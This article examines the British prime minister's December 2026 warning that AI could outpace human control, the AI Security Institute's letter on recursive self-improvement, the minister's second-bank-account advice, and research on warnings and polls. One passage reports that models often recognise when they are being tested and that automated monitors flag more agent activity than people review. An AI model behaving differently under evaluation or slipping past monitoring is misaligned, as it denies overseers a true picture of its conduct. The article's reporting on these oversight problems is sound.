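On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He admitted that the danger was uncertain and set out a policy plan, but he gave no probability, and there was nothing his listeners could do about the danger themselves. Two days later his AI minister suggested that people open a second bank account, which would protect them only against outages and cyber attacks.

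### The AISI letter

The warning followed a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. The department said on Saturday 28 November that it had taken services offline, according to Cyprus Mail. The next day the directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. Burnham read parts of it on Monday to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees, and the government published the letter that afternoon.

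The letter was mainly about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human help. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that AI agents already write code and run experiments for AI companies, while people still set the research priorities and judge the results. The institute worries about a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research and the research produces better AI. If the first generation of models took 12 months to develop and each later generation took half as long as the one before, five generations would take about 23 months instead of 60.

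Nobody knows whether the loop will work like that. Inc. Russia reports that AISI listed several things that could slow it down, including a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data and AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. But AISI also thought progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027.

Its evidence came partly from its own tests and partly from the companies. In August 2026 Anthropic's models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. These figures show that the companies are delegating much more work to AI. They are weaker evidence that research is moving faster, because the agents' work can turn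 out to be useless.

AISI was also concerned about oversight. If AI systems write more code than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check it, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), people already review only a small fraction of the agent activity that automated monitors flag, and models often recognise when someone is testing them. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* reports that AISI knew of no method that fully ensures models act as their developers intend.

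### What Burnham told MPs

Burnham read out AISI's conclusion that AI could outpace human control, with "potentially significant consequences for harm", along with AISI's statement that it was "highly uncertain" about this. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also called AI a potential "major force for good", and The Straits Times reports that he said it was not "all doom".

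He then turned to policy. 10 Downing Street lists four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The government had put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. Burnham hopes to agree the guardrails at a G20 summit in November 2027, though he conceded that the world could not wait until then to act. AISI has warned that progress could accelerate in 2027, and an agreement in November would come late in that year.

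The warning is vague about what might happen and how likely it is. "Significant consequences for harm" could mean a series of expensive cyber attacks or the end of humanity, and "could" fits a chance of 2% or 60%. AISI had good reason to avoid a single figure, since specialists' estimates differ by a factor of several hundred. But AISI could still have described one or two concrete outcomes, such as a model that nobody can shut down for a week, and said how confident it was about each.

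Burnham also did not say what would lead him to issue another warning or withdraw this one. The space agencies tracking asteroid 2024 YR4 had published such conditions in advance. The British government would find this harder, because AISI told Burnham that clear signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. The conditions would have to be based on earlier signs, such as AI leading half of a company's research, and someone outside the company would need to check the figure.

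### What changed in the retelling

The government's press release the next day omitted the words "highly uncertain". In it, Burnham says that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The release says that AI systems "could" build themselves without human control, but it does not say how unsure AISI was. ITPro also left the phrase out of its summary of AISI's view, under a headline saying that AI could soon operate without human control. LBC and The Straits Times kept the phrase, and the Associated Press wrote that AISI "is not certain" in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, published by WSOC-TV.

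Burnham also used "tipping point" in two senses. When addressing the MPs, Burnham meant the point at which a useful technology could start to do significant harm, which is a political judgement about benefits and harms. In the press release, the term meant the point at which AI can improve itself without human direction, a technical event that specialists could in principle look for. Someone who read both might reasonably think AISI had confirmed that this event was about to happen.

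The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions made this more confusing. Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet identified them. He added that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence of stolen personal data. As far as anyone knew, this was a case of misuse, which was a good reason to improve cyber defences but not evidence that AI was about to escape human control.

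He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase may come from victims and investigators becoming more likely to notice or report AI's involvement.

### The second bank account

In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan praised AISI's testing for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of policy. Later, on 1 December 2026, he suggested that he was worried about AI causing human extinction. The next morning he told BBC radio that he had two bank accounts "to add a bit of resilience" and that others might consider doing the same, according to LBC's *AI minister suggests precaution people can take amid threat of cyber attacks*. He also advised people to update their software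 promptly and use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

The advice was sensible and not new. Nikhil Rathi, head of the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had recently asked people to consider whether they had more than one account. But Newstream's *Raději si založte druhý účet, vyzývá Brity ministr pro AI* reports that the prime minister's office later said Narayan had made a personal comment and had not issued official guidance. By then foreign media were presenting the advice as British policy. Global News' headline *Open 2 bank accounts in case of cyberattack and AI disruptions* ends with "U.K. urges".

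A second account helps only if it is with a different banking group. If two banks are each out of action on one day in 200, and their outages are unrelated, both will be down on the same day about once in 40,000 days, or 110 years. But an attack on a payment network that both banks use would stop both cards at once, so the consumer group Which? also suggested keeping a small amount of cash at home.

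ITPro's *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* cites a Kroo Bank survey in which 47% of British adults already had more than one account, as the minister advises. The share was 58% among people aged 25 to 34 and 37% among those aged 55 to 64. HeadTopics' *Government AI Minister Advises Two Bank Accounts For Cyber Resilience* reports that Beverley Griffiths, a lecturer in security and resilience, supported the idea but warned that older people, people on low incomes and those without internet access might find a second account hard to manage.

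Neena Sharma, a cyber security specialist, found it funny that a country betting so heavily on AI was telling citizens to keep spare money in another bank or go back to cash. Jamie Akhtar, who runs a security company, took the advice as a worrying sign of how seriously the government now regarded the threat. Both reactions are understandable, because Narayan suggested this small precaution the day after he had talked about extinction. A listener could easily conclude that the government was recommending a second bank account as its response to the risk of extinction.

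Narayan also told listeners to be "very assured" that British banks were among the best protected in the world. Officials at L'Aquila had also reassured people, but they told them to relax, while Narayan recommended a precaution in case he was wrong.

### Why a warning needs something to do

In 1965 the psychologist Howard Leventhal and colleagues published an experiment on persuading Yale students to get a free tetanus injection. The students read a booklet about the disease, and some versions were more frightening than others. Some students also received a map showing the campus health centre and a suggestion to work out when they could go. About 28% of those with the map got the injection, compared with about 3% of those without it. The more frightening booklet changed students' attitudes but did not make them more likely to get the injection.

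The experiment was small, and getting a free injection a short walk away is an unusually easy precaution. Still, the result fits a theory that Kim Witte, a communication researcher, published in 1992. In her account, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is. If it seems serious, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. They try to reduce the danger if they think the answer to both is yes, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding the warning is exaggerated.

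Researchers disagree about how often frightening messages backfire in this way. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers in 2015 and found that such messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something, but the researchers found no conditions in which the messages reliably did harm. A warning that recommends no action may therefore be a missed opportunity more often than a cause of harm. Most of the studies concerned matters such as health, where the reader can usually do something, so they are a weak guide to how people react to a danger that only governments and companies can prevent.

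The government had sent a better-designed warning in April 2026. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and the minister Dan Jarvis wrote an open letter to business leaders, who could order the necessary work and pay for it. Kendall and Jarvis (2026) explained in *AI cyber threats* that serious cyber attacks used to depend on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do some of that work. According to Cyber Exchange's *AI cyber threats* (2026), they recommended that company boards take responsibility for cyber security and that larger firms follow a government code of practice.

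Burnham's warning also had an audience that could act, since he was asking other governments and AI companies for an agreement. He recommended the four guardrails to them. But millions of other people also heard the warning and could do little except worry or write to their MP.

### Household preparation in Sweden and Britain

In November 2024 Sweden's civil contingencies agency began sending more than five million households a new edition of *In Case of Crisis or War*, its brochure on rare disasters. The brochure covers war, extreme weather, terrorism and cyber attacks, and gives much the same practical advice for all of them. It advises households to be ready to manage for at least a week with their own water, food, warmth and means of getting news, and to have more than one way to pay. The agency also explains the public warning sirens, how to find a shelter, how to keep online accounts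 secure and how to recognise false information.

This advice is useful regardless of how likely each disaster is or what causes it. Every household gets the same document, so it reaches people who never visit government websites, and people can still read it when the internet is down.

Britain has relied more on its website, which recommends supplies such as bottled water, tinned food, a torch and a battery or wind-up radio. It now also has a campaign, "Be Ready", which covers emergencies such as cyber attacks and extreme weather. 24 Chasa's *Великобритания призовава хората да държат парите си в две различни банки*, citing the BBC, reports that the campaign advises people to keep banknotes, coins and bank cards at home in case electronic payments or cash machines stop working. Narayan's suggestion would have fitted easily into that campaign, and people might have found it less odd alongside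 advice about storms and floods.

The table gives a rough idea of which AI risks households can prepare for.

| Danger | What a household can do | What others have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or card outage | keep cash and an account with another banking group | restore payments |
| Power or water failure after a cyber attack | store water, food, a torch and a radio | repair networks and supply the vulnerable |
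| Fraud with cloned voices or stolen passwords | use two-factor login, call back on a known number | block payments and pursue criminals |
| Biological attack that AI made easier | follow health advice, have enough supplies to stay at home | detect the outbreak and provide treatment |
| AI agents outside human control | cope with the outages they cause | isolate networks and stop the agents |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | nothing practical | prevent it |

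Household preparation is most useful for the first few dangers, which are also the most likely. For the last one, people can act only as citizens, by voting, campaigning or choosing what to buy and whom to work for. Officials can say openly that households don't need to prepare any differently for it and that ministers are responsible for prevention. That would be more helpful than recommending a precaution that has little to do with the danger.

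### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of catastrophe warnings often argue that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk or described its present harms or its benefits, then reported how worried they were about various risks.

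Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate problems, such as biased decisions and misinformation, than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry and that warnings about extinction use it up. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from following months of news coverage. The experiments also measured the public's concerns, whereas some critics worry more about ministers, journalists and research funders, who have to choose how to spend their time and money.

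More urgent wording doesn't necessarily increase support for policy either. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups drawn from a sample of about 2,400 American adults that experts expected AI to transform the economy by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but had little effect on their support for measures such as retraining or a universal basic income. The study was about jobs, not mass death, so it is only indirect evidence about Burnham's warning.

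Trust in the government and in AI companies also seems to matter. Justin Bullock and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans' attitudes to AI and found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support regulation, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. This correlation doesn't show that a warning from a trusted government would change anyone's mind, and the researchers did not test warnings from AI companies.

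### What polls measure

In 2026 YouGov found that one in three Britons named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15% a year earlier. This is strong evidence that AI now comes to mind when people think about extinction, but much weaker evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

YouGov's one in three can include people who are far less worried about AI than some of those it leaves out. It would include a respondent who thinks humanity has a one in a million chance of dying out this century, with AI the most likely cause. It would leave out a respondent who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic each have a 15% chance.

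AI's ranking can also change because people's views of the other items on the list change. If people become less afraid of a pandemic, AI may move into their top three even if their opinion of AI has not changed. The question also does not measure when people expect the danger, how much they think about it, or what they would give up to reduce it.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence" in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half said they were more concerned and about one in ten more excited. Someone could choose "more concerned" because of unemployment, school essays or bad customer service, so the result, like YouGov's, does not measure fear of catastrophe.

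The same year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, polled 2,000 Americans. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first, and it is easy to agree to the second condition when nobody mentions the drawbacks of delay. The figure does not show whether voters would accept higher prices or slower medical research in return for safer AI.

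### Alarm and complacency

Politicians disagree about whether the public needs warnings. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in September 2026. The same week, a bipartisan group of ten members of the House of Representatives called recent incidents "warning shots" and wrote that Congress might not get another, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

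Much of the criticism in Britain was that Burnham had been slow. The Week collected several commentators' reactions. Tom Ough of UnHerd wrote that it reflected poorly on the prime minister that he had taken AI seriously only after a cyber attack and a letter from officials. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought Downing Street wanted to show it had a grip on the issue. When MPs asked Burnham about the dangers in September, he had agreed that AI posed risks to national security but added that it could also help keep the country safe.

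Alarm about AI can also do harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is some evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but say it is less clear how much this will speed up AI development or what severe risks it will pose. They worry that a political backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. They recommend preparing now with measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears.

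A warning about encryption illustrates how people can react to the alarming part of a message and overlook the rest. On 2 December the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed developments that could affect the mathematics protecting online accounts and payments, but said the threat was not imminent. The next day the price of Bitcoin, which depends on such mathematics, fell by more than 14% at one point, as Money Talks News' *Afraid AI Is Coming for Your Money?* reports. Other news may have contributed, and some traders may have understood that the threat was not imminent but expected others to sell.

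### Whether to trust warnings from companies

The companies that warn about AI also sell it. Darren Jones, who had left the government by September, wrote that the debate ranged "from the end of humanity to claims of 'marketing hype'" ahead of the companies' share sales to the public. He wanted a treaty whichever view was right. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that people who build AI really fear it and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

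What a company does after warning about AI, and which of its claims outsiders can check, are more useful for judging the warning than the company's interest in publicity or its employees' sincerity. A company can profit from a real danger, and engineers can be honestly mistaken about what they are building.

On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said that after training a model that advances the state of the art, it would wait 14 days before using it to help improve later models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day calling for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI also said that it had paused much of its training and testing in September, and that this had weakened its competitive position.

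A delay is more convincing than an essay because the company gives something up, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much. Six weeks may matter a great deal in a close race, or the company may have needed some of that time anyway. OpenAI also asked for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster rivals. The request is reasonable, but it would also suit a market leader that wanted to slow its competitors down.

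AISI is more independent because it doesn't sell AI, but it relies on the companies for part of its evidence. Inc. Russia notes that much of the data in the letter came from the developers' internal estimates. Companies also use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model before its release.

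Several people have therefore asked for better access. In December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said that independent evaluators should be able to examine AI updates before their release, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026). She also wanted Britain to work with China on the risks, although she regarded Beijing as a security threat. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that transparency should be a condition of operating in Britain. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee asked the government whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. AISI planned to publish draft standards on monitoring and transparency within weeks, but those would also be voluntary, so companies could still decide how much evidence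 to provide for future public warnings.
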